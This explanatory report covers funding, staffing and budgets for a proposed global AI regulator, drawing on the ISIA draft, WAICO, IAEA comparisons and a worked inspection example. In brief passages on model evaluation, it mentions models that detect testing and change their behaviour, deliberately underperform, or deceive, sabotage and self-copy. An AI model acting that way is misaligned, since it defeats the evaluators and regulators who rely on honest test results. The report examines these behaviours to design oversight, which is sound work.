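# Funding and staffing a global AI regulator: mandatory member contributions and international experts

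## What a global AI regulator is and who has proposed one

A global AI regulator would be an intergovernmental body with power to set rules for advanced AI and check compliance with them. No such body exists as of December 2026. The UN Secretary-General, at least one leading AI company and a number of academics and campaigners have called for something similar, but they disagree about who should lead it and whether it should carry out inspections. Their proposals mostly discuss what the body would be for and leave funding and staffing for later. But a regulator will be unable to use its powers if it cannot collect its members' dues or hire people who understand the AI systems it oversees.

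### How a treaty-based organisation works

An organisation of this kind normally starts with a treaty. Governments negotiate and sign a text, and each then ratifies it, formally consenting to be bound. When enough have ratified, the treaty enters into force and the organisation exists in law. A conference of all the members, a smaller council and a secretariat of permanent staff then usually share the work.

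A draft treaty for an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) is a good example of this arrangement because it describes each organ in detail. The draft appears on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Each state has one vote in the ISIA's Conference of the Parties, which meets at least once a year, settles overall policy, adopts the budget and elects members of the Executive Council. The conference is too large to manage the agency from week to week, so the 15-member council does. Five of the council's seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the other ten go to states elected for two-year terms, with the seats spread across regions. The council recommends the budget to the conference,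 appoints the director-general and approves challenge inspections (inspections of sites where someone suspects a breach).

The Technical Secretariat does the daily work under the director-general, who serves a four-year term, renewable once, unless the council recalls them sooner. If delay would pose a security risk, the draft lets the director-general immediately change the amount of computing at which the treaty's limits on AI training begin, or the boundaries of the research it restricts. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, so until then the rules for the world's AI industry could depend on the technical judgement of the director-general and the staff they have hired.

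The conference controls all this mainly through the regular budget, which funds core work and is approved by the members. For example, the assembly of the World Organisation for Animal Health set its 2026 regular budget at €21,870,100, with income equal to expenses, and left its council to check that the year's work programme stayed within that sum (WOAH, 2025).

Most of the money for a regular budget comes from assessed contributions, the yearly sums that member states must pay under the founding treaty. Voluntary contributions are sums that states or other donors choose to give, often for a stated purpose. The ISIA draft uses both. Assessed contributions, on a scale derived from the UN's, pay for the regular budget, while members may give extra for safety research and for helping other members build expertise. Because the regular budget funds the inspectors, a donor who stops giving voluntary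 money can leave a training programme short of funds without affecting inspections.

If an agency had a regular budget of $200 million a year, a member with a 5 percent share would owe $10 million every year, even if it disliked the previous year's inspections. Giving another $10 million for training courses would not reduce what it owes.

Voting rules determine which members control how contributions are spent. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, most UN agencies decide by majority, while smaller organisations and those concerned with security tend to require unanimity. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank weight their members' votes. Unanimity makes it easier to persuade states to join, since other members cannot exploit them, and compliance is high, but decisions are slow. Majority voting is quicker,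 but it lets many members who pay little outvote the few who pay most. An AI regulator would be as broad as a UN agency but deal with security, so neither majority voting nor unanimity suits it well. The ISIA proposal uses majority voting for nearly everything. The five permanent members keep their seats but have no veto, apparently not even over inspections of their own data centres. The United States and China seem very unlikely to sign the proposal as it stands.

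### Four functions that proposals mix

People who call for "an international body for AI" may have any of four jobs in mind.

Scientific assessment means gathering and publishing evidence on what AI systems can do and how they might cause harm. The assessors have no power over anyone. Coordination means giving governments a place to share information and align their policies more closely. Standard setting goes further by creating common rules and methods, such as a shared way to run a model evaluation (a structured test of what an AI model can do and how it behaves). Inspection or enforcement means checking whether states and companies follow the rules and acting when they do not. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, for example, inspects sites and monitors the destruction of stockpiles under a convention with 193 parties.

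Only a body with both of the last two functions is a regulator in the sense used here. The functions face different obstacles, which is why an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, treats scientific consensus and political coordination separately. Forecasts of AI progress are so variable and subjective that a scientific body might struggle however well funded it was. Political coordination may meet resistance from states that don't want to hand decisions on such a sensitive technology to a central organisation.

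The functions also need different members. A scientific report has more authority when many states take part, and it loses little if one large state stays away. Inspection is close to useless unless it includes the few states where companies train the most capable models.

### The proposals and their backers

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has pressed for international oversight of AI for at least three years. UN News' *At UK’s AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight* (2023) reports that he told the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England, that oversight should be based on the principles of the UN Charter. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026, when people inside the AI companies were calling for a pause, he was arguing that isolated and unverifiable voluntary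 pauses would not solve the problem.

Guterres made the most specific call on 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, where he asked member states to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, backed by independent and credible oversight. As a starting point he suggested shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. A day later, he spoke to the Security Council of common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). These proposals cover coordination and standard setting. He also asked for oversight but did not assign it to any particular body, so the framework could create a regulator or only produce a written agreement.

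The deadline also falls after Guterres, who set it, leaves office at the end of 2026. As of 24 November, the UN had not selected his successor. *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report in The Express Tribune, calls international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. That is a journalist's judgment, but a Secretary-General can only ask states to act, and the two that matter most have not agreed.

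Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga nominated to succeed him, went further, saying in September that the world should regulate AI the way it regulates nuclear weapons. Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), a Lithuanian version of the story, lists her among eight candidates. She wanted the United States and China to reach an agreement and conceded that the Security Council's paralysis was a problem. Her reported remarks don't describe how an agency would be designed, so the nuclear comparison shows how seriously she takes the matter more than what she would build.

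OpenAI's proposal starts with the states that lead in AI. In May 2026 the company supported a global governance body under American leadership, with China as a member. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relies on reporting by Bloomberg, says the body would likely set safety benchmarks, share information about risks, and coordinate policy on high-risk uses. None of these tasks involves inspecting developers, although the headline uses the word "watchdog".

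Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, returned to the subject on 2 July, calling in the *Financial Times* for a "simple framework" and a US-led forum of governments, independent technical experts and others. Four days later, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman and the computer scientist Wendy Hall, who had both worked with the UN's advisory body on AI, replied in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026). They granted that such a forum would be better than leaving every country to improvise, but were struck that Altman's article, published in the week before the UN's first intergovernmental meeting on AI governance, did not mention the UN. They wrote that companies should be heard but should not set the terms.

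Chesterman and Hall instead propose an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. It would maintain a shared base of evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments build the capacity to regulate, and give them a trusted place to exchange information about the most serious risks. It would not license every model. A coalition of willing states, including the United Kingdom, France, India, Japan and Singapore, could start the agency without a universal treaty and without the two AI superpowers, whose participation Chesterman and Hall consider indispensable only in the long run.

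They disagree with Altman mostly about who should be included first. He starts with the states that have the leading developers, while they start with everyone the technology affects. Their worry about letting Washington and Beijing block the process is fair. But an agency that began without those two would have no right to enter most of the companies that matter and no contributions from the world's two largest economies. It could do useful work on standards and training, but it could not yet regulate.

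The ISIA draft proposes an agency to verify compliance with a treaty that limits how much computing anyone may use to train AI, covers large clusters of chips and restricts some kinds of research. The draft is the only proposal here centred on inspection, and probably the one furthest from any government's current policy.

### What already exists

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies by consensus. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the technology's risks, opportunities and impact, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together all 193 member states to discuss policy, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. In June 2026 the panel warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm and was outpacing governments' ability to adapt, according to UNRIC's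 *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. The panel's mandate is to assess, and it cannot order a company to do anything. The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and GDN Online noted at the time that the meeting was not meant to forge a treaty. The UN therefore has the first function and part of the second.

The other newcomer is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Chinese initiative headquartered in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Eight more states joined soon afterwards. The members listed in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing from SESEC, a European standards office in China, include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not the United States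 or any EU member. By 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). China's legislature had voted to ratify the agreement three days earlier, in a session covered in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first state to ratify the agreement, which takes effect after three ratifications.

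The founding text is public, and SESEC points to a copy on the Digital Watch website. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has examined its main provisions. WAICO has two organs, a Council and a Secretariat, while the ISIA would have three. The Council makes decisions in plenary sessions, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. Its quorum is two-thirds of all member states, so it seems to do the work of a conference as well.

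Under Article 9, WAICO's Council sets each member's annual contribution on a scale that starts from the member's class in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. The Union has ten contribution classes and an extra one for the least developed states. The Council may also consider a member's level of development and capacity to pay. WAICO can accept money from international organisations, corporations and individuals if the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's purposes, so an AI company could in principle help fund it. It can also earn revenue from cooperative projects. A member that withdraws must give at least a year's notice and still owes any contributions already due. Much of the detail depends on financial regulations that the Council will adopt.

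Neither Magliveras nor SESEC reports any rules on how the Secretariat will hire staff, what it will pay them or how long they will serve. SESEC adds that WAICO was still settling its leadership when SESEC wrote about it.

Experts disagree about whether WAICO could grow into a regulator. Magliveras thinks that it might produce legally binding principles and guidelines without a further treaty, and that the UN would then find its work hard to ignore. Veronika Blablová, one of several experts in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), doubts that norm-setting is the right place to start. She sees WAICO mostly as a way to group AI projects that China already runs with individual developing countries. The functions in the agreement, which include matching supply with demand, building capacity and aligning standards, fit her reading better. Magliveras's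 account mentions no power to inspect.

### One body or several linked ones

A single body need not perform all four functions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) divides the work among four linked institutions. National regulators apply rules to companies that use more than a set amount of computing to train a model. An International AI Agency harmonises and monitors those national regimes, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. A Secure Chips Agreement bars states whose regimes the agency has not certified from importing the most advanced AI chips, which gives them an incentive to comply. The United States and its allies pool their largest training runs in a public-private partnership.

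This structure is attractive because each part can start as soon as it has enough political support. National rules do not have to wait for a treaty, and the agency can grow out of the existing network of government AI institutes. The international staff could also be smaller, since national regulators would handle most daily contact with companies. Belfield expects the whole structure to take years or decades to build, as the nuclear one did.

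That nuclear history can support either side. States founded the IAEA in 1957, more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so the treaty's negotiators could assign some of its functions to an agency that already had staff and a budget. Belfield would follow the same order for AI, with the agency first and the treaty later. The ISIA proposal draws on the same history to argue that its treaty must create an agency itself, because AI has no existing one to call on.

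Splitting the work among several bodies means that each needs its own budget vote and must recruit from a small pool of specialists. It also lets states join the bodies they like and avoid the one that inspects. Belfield's chip agreement is meant to address this second problem, but it relies on a supply chain in which one to three companies control many of the steps, and on advanced AI continuing to need enormous, visible concentrations of chips. Belfield concedes that big improvements in algorithms, or in training a model across scattered sites, would make the scheme much less compelling.

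## The expertise each task needs

Whether states create one agency or several, they will need people to set technical thresholds, test models, track chips, inspect data centres, protect secrets, analyse states' declarations, decide whether anyone broke a rule, and hear objections to those decisions. These tasks often require different skills. An engineer who can infer what a data centre is doing from its power use may know nothing about pathogens, and neither the engineer nor a biologist is likely to write a finding that withstands a legal challenge.

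*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes most of this work in detail. Its draft treaty keeps the seven technical divisions of the ISIA proposal but puts them under a council that starts with only the United States and China. The treaty would halt most frontier AI development, a far stricter limit than most governments would consider, but milder rules would need much the same kinds of staff.

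### Setting thresholds and testing models

A threshold is a number that determines who must report, ask permission or stop. Scher and colleagues set their thresholds in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of computing. Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for those above 10^22. The staff who maintain the thresholds receive reports of planned training runs, test results and research on new training methods, and propose changes, with reasons. The work needs machine-learning researchers who have trained large models, hardware engineers who know how fast chips run in practice, and a lawyer who can turn the result into a definition.

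These numbers go out of date quickly. Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored facilities. A set of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But on the historical trend they cite, the computing needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. After two years, an equally capable model would need a ninth as much, and the same 16 chips could train it in under three months. A single invention can make the computing needed fall faster than the trend. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of computing. If nobody on the threshold team followed training research closely, the agency would learn of the next such jump after developers had used it.

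Model evaluation starts with access to the model, or to copies saved during training, along with the training data and the developer's own results. The evaluators then report what the model can do, under what conditions, and how sure they are. Cyber tests need people who break into computer systems professionally and can build a realistic network for the model to attack. Biological tests need people with laboratory experience, who know which steps in making a pathogen are difficult and can tell real help from textbook material. Tests for loss of control need researchers who study deception, sabotage and self-copying by models. All three groups need engineers who can get the best performance out of a model, since a new way of prompting can make an old model do much better. They also need statisticians, because a few failed attempts are weak evidence that a model can't do something.

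When one of these skills is missing, the likely result is a false all-clear. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) sensibly proposes that auditors state how any missing expertise limits their conclusions. An agency without a virologist should therefore report that it did not test whether an AI system gives help with viruses, rather than report that it found no such help.

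According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of the leading AI companies and their contractors. No institution yet accredits AI evaluators, so a regulator would have to judge applicants' skill itself, which is hard before it has skilled staff.

### Tracking chips and inspecting data centres

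Chip tracking resembles accounting, so it needs auditors as well as semiconductor specialists. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, each state has 120 days to submit a register of every cluster larger than 16 H100s or their equivalent, listing the chips' location, type, quantity and connections, and serial numbers where available. The state must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The auditors and specialists compare the register with sales and shipping records to produce an inventory the agency can trust. Without them, a state could report working chips as broken and run them elsewhere. To prevent this, the draft counts broken chips as working until the agency certifies their destruction.

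Inspectors must also find out what the chips are doing. With 2025 methods, training a model needs far faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so a network engineer can learn a lot from the cabling. Other specialists measure power and heat, maintain tamper-proof cameras, or rerun a declared job to see whether it behaves as the operator described. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds design information verification, an IAEA practice. Similar checks on data centres would help ensure that no hidden room holds undeclared chips, and a construction engineer would be better at them than an AI researcher.

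The number of inspectors an agency needs depends on how good its monitoring equipment is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more optimistic because physical access can often replace verification technology that is not ready, though the agency then needs staff to make up for every missing device. Scher and colleagues consider two to five years the most relevant estimate for developing secure on-chip monitoring features. Until then, they expect either constant on-site monitoring or chips that stay switched off. A new agency would therefore probably need more inspectors in its first years than later.

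### Protecting secrets and weighing evidence

A regulator that examines every leading developer's models would be a very attractive target for spies. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND, on which no AI company had reached level three by September 2024. Level three should stop criminal groups and disloyal insiders, but stopping a state requires the upper end of level four or level five. The agency would need security engineers, vetting officers and administrators who can run isolated computer systems. These staff would receive code, data and model files, control colleagues' access to them and record every use. A single serious leak would give developers a good reason to resist the next inspection.

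Scher and colleagues reduce the risk by letting staff review code and data at the training site, under supervision, and by forbidding inspectors to carry storage devices out. But their draft also requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China, unfiltered, so even an excellent security team could not keep an American developer's training code from the Chinese government. Another article of the draft says that states will not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. Negotiators would have to reconcile these two rules before anyone could define the head of security's job.

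Information analysts work with the chip registers, satellite images, suppliers' documents, electricity data, whistleblowers' reports and intelligence from member states. They produce an assessment that either closes a case or supports a request for an inspection. The draft relies mainly on states for intelligence, so the analysts must be able to recognise material that a government has planted or selected to hurt a rival. They also need colleagues who can interview whistleblowers without revealing their identities. Poor analysis could lead the agency to accuse a country of a violation because of a faulty cooling system, or to dismiss a real violation as an equipment fault.

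### Deciding on breaches and hearing objections

The technical staff establish facts, but in Scher and colleagues' draft the Executive Council decides whether those facts amount to a violation. Its members represent governments and may have no technical training. They need a short, reasoned finding that separates what inspectors saw from what they inferred, and someone who can answer questions about it. Without these, they are likely to vote according to their alliances.

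A state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days, half the maximum that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If that doesn't resolve the complaint, the council takes over. Only states can use the procedure, so a company that disputes a finding about its data centre has to persuade its government to object on its behalf.

The regulator needs expertise in six fields of law, and few lawyers know more than two or three of them well. Treaty lawyers interpret the founding text and deal with states that deny it applies. The IAEA (2026) faced such a dispute after telling Iran on 29 January that, without declarations and access, it could not rule out that declared nuclear material had been diverted. Iran replied four days later that acts of aggression and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable, an argument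 that better measurements would not have answered.

Specialists in administrative procedure make sure the accused party receives notice, sees the evidence and is told the reasons for the decision, because a correct finding can still be overturned if the agency reached it unfairly. Trade-secret lawyers decide how much of a company's training method the finding may reveal. Privacy lawyers are needed because training data can include medical records and other personal details, which inspectors may have no right to read.

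The agency needs a local lawyer for each country with important data centres, because inspections depend on domestic law, which differs between countries. Export controls can prevent an inspection. American law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign person as an export, even inside the United States, and may require a licence. Showing technical files to a Brazilian inspector in Virginia could therefore require one unless Congress or the Commerce Department made an exception. Domestic law also determines who can give inspectors access. After ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States passed a separate statute in 1998 and issued regulations to make its companies comply.

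### How the ISIA's divisions fit the work

The ISIA draft on If Anyone Builds It lists the seven divisions but doesn't describe their staff. The table matches each division with the tasks it would probably take on and the people those tasks require.

| ISIA division | Likely tasks | People needed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Tracking and Manufacturing Safeguards | Chip registers, transfers, factory monitoring | Auditors, supply-chain analysts, semiconductor engineers | Export-control advice sits in another division |
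| Chip Use Verification Safeguards | Data-centre inspections | Power, network, hardware and construction engineers | Few people have done this job before |
| Research Controls | Classifying restricted research, interviewing researchers | Machine-learning scientists, interviewers | Unnecessary if the treaty does not restrict research |
| Information Consolidation | Declarations, intelligence, whistleblowers | Information and imagery analysts, statisticians | Depends on states for intelligence |
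| Technical Reviews | Model evaluation, evidence for thresholds | Machine-learning engineers, cyber specialists, biologists | No clear owner for the thresholds themselves |
| Administration and Finance | Budget, recruitment | Accountants, recruiters | Vetting staff is a security job as well |
| Legal and Compliance | Advice, drafting of findings | Lawyers in all six fields | Cannot independently hear objections to its own work |

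No division is dedicated to protecting confidential model information, although every other division depends on that protection. The director-general could fix this quickly, since the draft lets them create and disband divisions. The director-general also formally proposes thresholds, and would need a small permanent team to reconcile the advice of Technical Reviews, which would supply much of the evidence, and the chip divisions, which would supply the rest.

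Objections are harder to accommodate because a hearing officer who reported to the director-general would be reviewing their own employer's work. The conference could appoint an outside panel, but the treaty would have to provide for the panel and include a rule on whether companies may appear before it.

### What the IAEA's staff can and cannot teach

The IAEA employs many specialists whom an AI regulator would not need. Argonne National Laboratory's *Careers at the IAEA* lists entomologists, soil scientists and cancer doctors, because the agency also promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Its Department of Safeguards, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, is the better comparison. The department had more than 800 people in 2017 (IAEA, *Faces of Safeguards*, 2017), twice the illustrative agency's entire staff.

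According to Argonne National Laboratory, that department employs not only inspectors but also information analysts with experience in non-proliferation, engineers who install remote monitoring systems, specialists in mapping software and IT security, and statisticians who assess the quality of laboratory measurements. In July 2025 a vacancy list from Italy's Permanent Mission in Vienna included posts for a satellite-imagery analyst and a safeguards software engineer. An IAEA vacancy notice for an inspector describes a job that combines evidence from state declarations, measurements, design checks, surveillance records, environmental samples and open sources. Most of these jobs would carry over to an AI regulator if the staff had some retraining.

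The main exception is the mass spectrometry specialist, who measures the isotopes in samples that inspectors bring back. In 2023 the IAEA collected 600 environmental samples and 565 samples of nuclear material. It also carried out 3,136 verifications, which took 14,302 days in the field, or about four and a half days each. An AI regulator has no instrument that can measure a model in a comparable way.

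Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, identifies the difficulty of evaluating models as the central weakness of proposals for an "IAEA for AI". Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of fissile material, but evaluators can show only that a model has a capability, not that it lacks one. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, also faces the problem that some models can tell when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. Rost also argues that evaluators of capabilities need to be as capable as the party they are evaluating, unlike inspectors of physical material.

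That last claim is too strong, because an evaluator can see that a model has broken into a test network without being able to do it themselves. But when the model fails, the evaluator may not know whether it lacked the ability, was badly prompted or deliberately underperformed. The objection is therefore right about negative results, which are the results a regulator would want before approving a model.

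Belfield's work suggests responding by regulating the computing that produces capability. Chips are physical, expensive and countable. The chip supply chain also has only a handful of companies, so it should be easier to watch than the nuclear industry, where Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each good under international export controls. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they limit computing instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it.

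The reply works well for large data centres but is weaker for smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites with around 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100, but the limit they propose is 16. Inspectors also can't learn anything about an already trained model by counting chips. The IAEA comparison therefore applies to rules about computing, but mostly not to rules about what models can do. A regulator with both kinds of rules needs something close to the IAEA's safeguards department, plus a group of evaluators with no IAEA equivalent.

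Scholars still find the nuclear comparison useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works and concluded that finding a nuclear policy unsuitable for AI is an important lesson. That is a fair defence of the research, but it doesn't identify which experts an AI regulator should hire instead of mass spectrometry specialists.

### A worked inspection

Suppose the illustrative agency, with its 400 staff and $200 million regular budget, enforces the limits in Scher and colleagues' draft. A company has permission for a training run of about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, below the ban threshold of 10^24. The run uses 2,000 H100s for six days, and the data centre draws more electricity than it should.

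Two information analysts, a statistician and a power engineer first look for innocent explanations. They calculate that if the chips worked at 40 percent of their maximum speed, as the company declared, the run used about 8.2 × 10^23 FLOP. At 50 percent, it would have used about 1.03 × 10^24 FLOP and would have broken the limit. A treaty lawyer confirms that the readings count as credible information, and another member state requests a challenge inspection. The council approves the request, and the host state has 24 hours to provide access.

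Nine people travel to the site: a lead inspector, two data-centre engineers, a chip specialist, two machine-learning engineers, a security officer, a lawyer who knows the host state's law, and an interpreter. Both the host state and the state that requested the inspection have approved them in advance, since states can refuse inspectors. The engineers check serial numbers and cabling and read the training logs. The run has probably finished by then, so the team has to reconstruct what happened. With 20,000 chips, the same run would have taken about 14 hours, which is less time than the host state has to let inspectors in.

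Two more machine-learning engineers, who did not travel, rerun part of the job on the same type of chip. With the statistician's help, they estimate that the original run used between 46 and 52 percent of maximum speed. The limit falls just under 49 percent, so the evidence suggests a breach but does not prove one. A lawyer and an engineer from outside the inspection team write the finding and leave out details of the company's training method.

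The host state objects on the company's behalf, saying that some of the computing shouldn't count because it went into restarts after hardware failures and never improved the model. The draft leaves open both a question of treaty interpretation (does wasted computing belong to a training run?) and one of procedure (must the agency prove a breach, or the company prove compliance?). A panel of three outsiders could advise the council: an expert in administrative procedure, a trade-secret lawyer and a machine-learning engineer with no part in the case.

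The case has occupied 18 of the agency's staff, or 4.5 percent, plus the panel. Scher and colleagues allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each state's territory. If inspections in the United States and China both reached that limit, the agency would start one about every nine days and would often have several teams working at once.

### Permanent staff and experts on call

Permanent staff should provide any skill the agency needs every week, at a few hours' notice, or in close contact with secrets. That means permanent staff for security, chip accounting and information analysis, as well as lead inspectors, the threshold team, a core of model evaluators, and lawyers for treaty law and procedure. Virologists, construction engineers, interpreters and lawyers for particular countries can come from a roster because the agency needs them only irregularly. They would still need vetting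 and state approval beforehand, since 24 hours is too short to arrange either.

The IAEA's rosters speed up hiring but do not supply experts for a week at a time. Its vacancy notice *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P4)* (2025) says the selection may produce a list of pre-approved candidates for future posts.

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) offers a closer model for experts on call. Experts on its proposed committee would keep their normal jobs and meet monthly. The committee would exclude current employees of governments or companies but accept former ones, and each working group could include up to three specialists with industry ties. The same rules would suit a hearing panel or an annual review of thresholds, but not inspectors, who have to leave at once and may be away for days.

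National AI institutes could lend evaluators and testing tools. The UK institute has already published its evaluation software, Inspect, for others to use. But *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026) reports that the national authorities in charge of AI rules have limited or no technical expertise in assessing AI, depending on the country. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) likewise finds that governments struggle to provide the expertise needed to oversee AI agents. Most loans would therefore come from a few well-equipped states, some of which are home to the companies being tested.

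The agency could also rely on private auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that they should do most of the assessment while public authorities set and enforce the rules, as with company accounts. The agency would then employ fewer evaluators, but the auditors would recruit from the same small pool. Researchers cited in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* worry about that pool's social ties to the leading companies. The agency would also need enough evaluators of its own to repeat some of the tests, because it could not otherwise tell whether an audit had been done carefully.

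## What the regulator would cost

A regulator's budget depends largely on the tasks that states assign to it. A body that only summarises research needs a few dozen experts and a place to meet. A body that repeats developers' tests and enters data centres also needs engineers, chips and secure buildings, and must pay for them even in years when nobody breaks the rules.

Curl (2024), in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, gives a rough idea of the sums. Curl took the recent annual budgets of 20 international organisations, sorted them into six groups by function, and suggested a yearly range for an AI organisation in each group:

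- scientific consensus: $5 million to $50 million
- political coordination: $50 million to $500 million
- enforcing standards: $50 million to $500 million
- managing systemic risks and responding to crises: $100 million to $1 billion
- joint research: $1 billion to $10 billion
- sharing AI's benefits: $1 billion to $10 billion

The cheapest organisation Curl mentions is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which costs $10 million a year because the scientists who write its reports are volunteers. Curl doubts that relying on volunteers would work for AI, where reports would need updating far more often than every five to seven years. At the expensive end, states spend $3 billion a year on the International Space Station.

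These ranges are analogies with the budgets of existing organisations. Curl calls those budgets "imperfect proxies" and does not count the posts, inspections or chips an AI organisation would need. The top of every range is ten times the bottom, so a finance ministry could use them to judge whether to expect millions or billions, but not whether $200 million is enough. The comparison also depends on how much of each organisation one counts. The IAEA's whole regular budget is slightly above Curl's ceiling for enforcing standards, while its verification work alone is well inside the range.

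### What comparable bodies spend

IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026, including €171.4 million for nuclear verification (39 percent of the operating budget). The agency has around 2,500 employees, 350 of them inspectors, according to Heise's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*. The verification figure understates what a separate inspectorate would cost, because the IAEA budgets for management and administration under another heading. Adding a proportional share of that heading would bring the cost of verification to about €219 million, or roughly $260 million.

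The chemical weapons inspectorate, the OPCW, is much smaller. It approved a budget of €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification, and planned 210 inspections of industrial sites (OPCW, 2025). Dividing the verification budget by the number of inspections gives about €158,000 each, but this overstates the cost of an industrial inspection because the same money also pays for checks on chemical weapons and their destruction.

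National bodies employ staff more like those an AI regulator would need. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) receives £66 million per financial year. It had about 250 staff in August 2025, around 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises it an additional £120 million, but one can't add that to the yearly figure without knowing how many years it covers. AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing, which it lists separately from its funding. An international agency would have no supercomputers to use unless a member lent them.

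The EU AI Office has fewer people but more power, because it can demand information from companies, evaluate their models and impose penalties. It had more than 125 staff in 2025. Transformer puts its funding at €46.5 million and compares this with the £100 million that AISI began with, so the figure may be a starting sum rather than a yearly budget. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that only 71 people work in the two units that handle compliance and the risks of the most advanced models, and expects about 40 more posts in 2027. The think tank Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* If one bloc needs that many, 400 does not seem excessive for a worldwide agency that also tracks chips and inspects data centres.

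The dollar amounts below use $1.18 to the euro and $1.34 to the pound.

| Body | Budget | In dollars | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, whole agency | €442.1 million | $522 million | About 2,500 |
| IAEA, verification only | €171.4 million | $202 million | More than 800 in 2017 |
| OPCW | €82.9 million | $98 million | Budget decision leaves the number to an appendix |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million | $88 million | About 250 in 2025 |
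| EU AI Office | €46.5 million | $55 million | More than 125 in 2025 |
| Illustrative agency | $200 million | $200 million | 400 |

The illustrative agency would spend about as much as the IAEA spends on verification, with perhaps half the staff. Its budget would be $500,000 per employee, compared with about $354,000 at AISI. The difference comes from the $60 million a year for computing and model access, without which the agency would spend $350,000 per employee.

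### A budget for the illustrative agency

The illustrative agency spends half its money on staff. "Full cost" in the table means pay, pensions, allowances, recruitment, training and equipment. The other two groups are computing and model access ($60 million) and inspections, security and premises ($40 million), and the split within them is also an assumption.

| Line | What it covers | Yearly cost |
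|---|---|---|
| Staff | 400 people at a full cost of $250,000 | $100 million |
| Computing | Chips for running tests and repeating parts of declared training runs | $40 million |
| Model access | Usage charges and secure connections to developers' systems | $20 million |
| Inspections | 100 visits at $150,000, excluding inspectors' pay | $15 million |
| Security | Isolated networks, guards, vetting checks | $13 million |
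| Premises | Offices and secure rooms | $12 million |
| Total | | $200 million |

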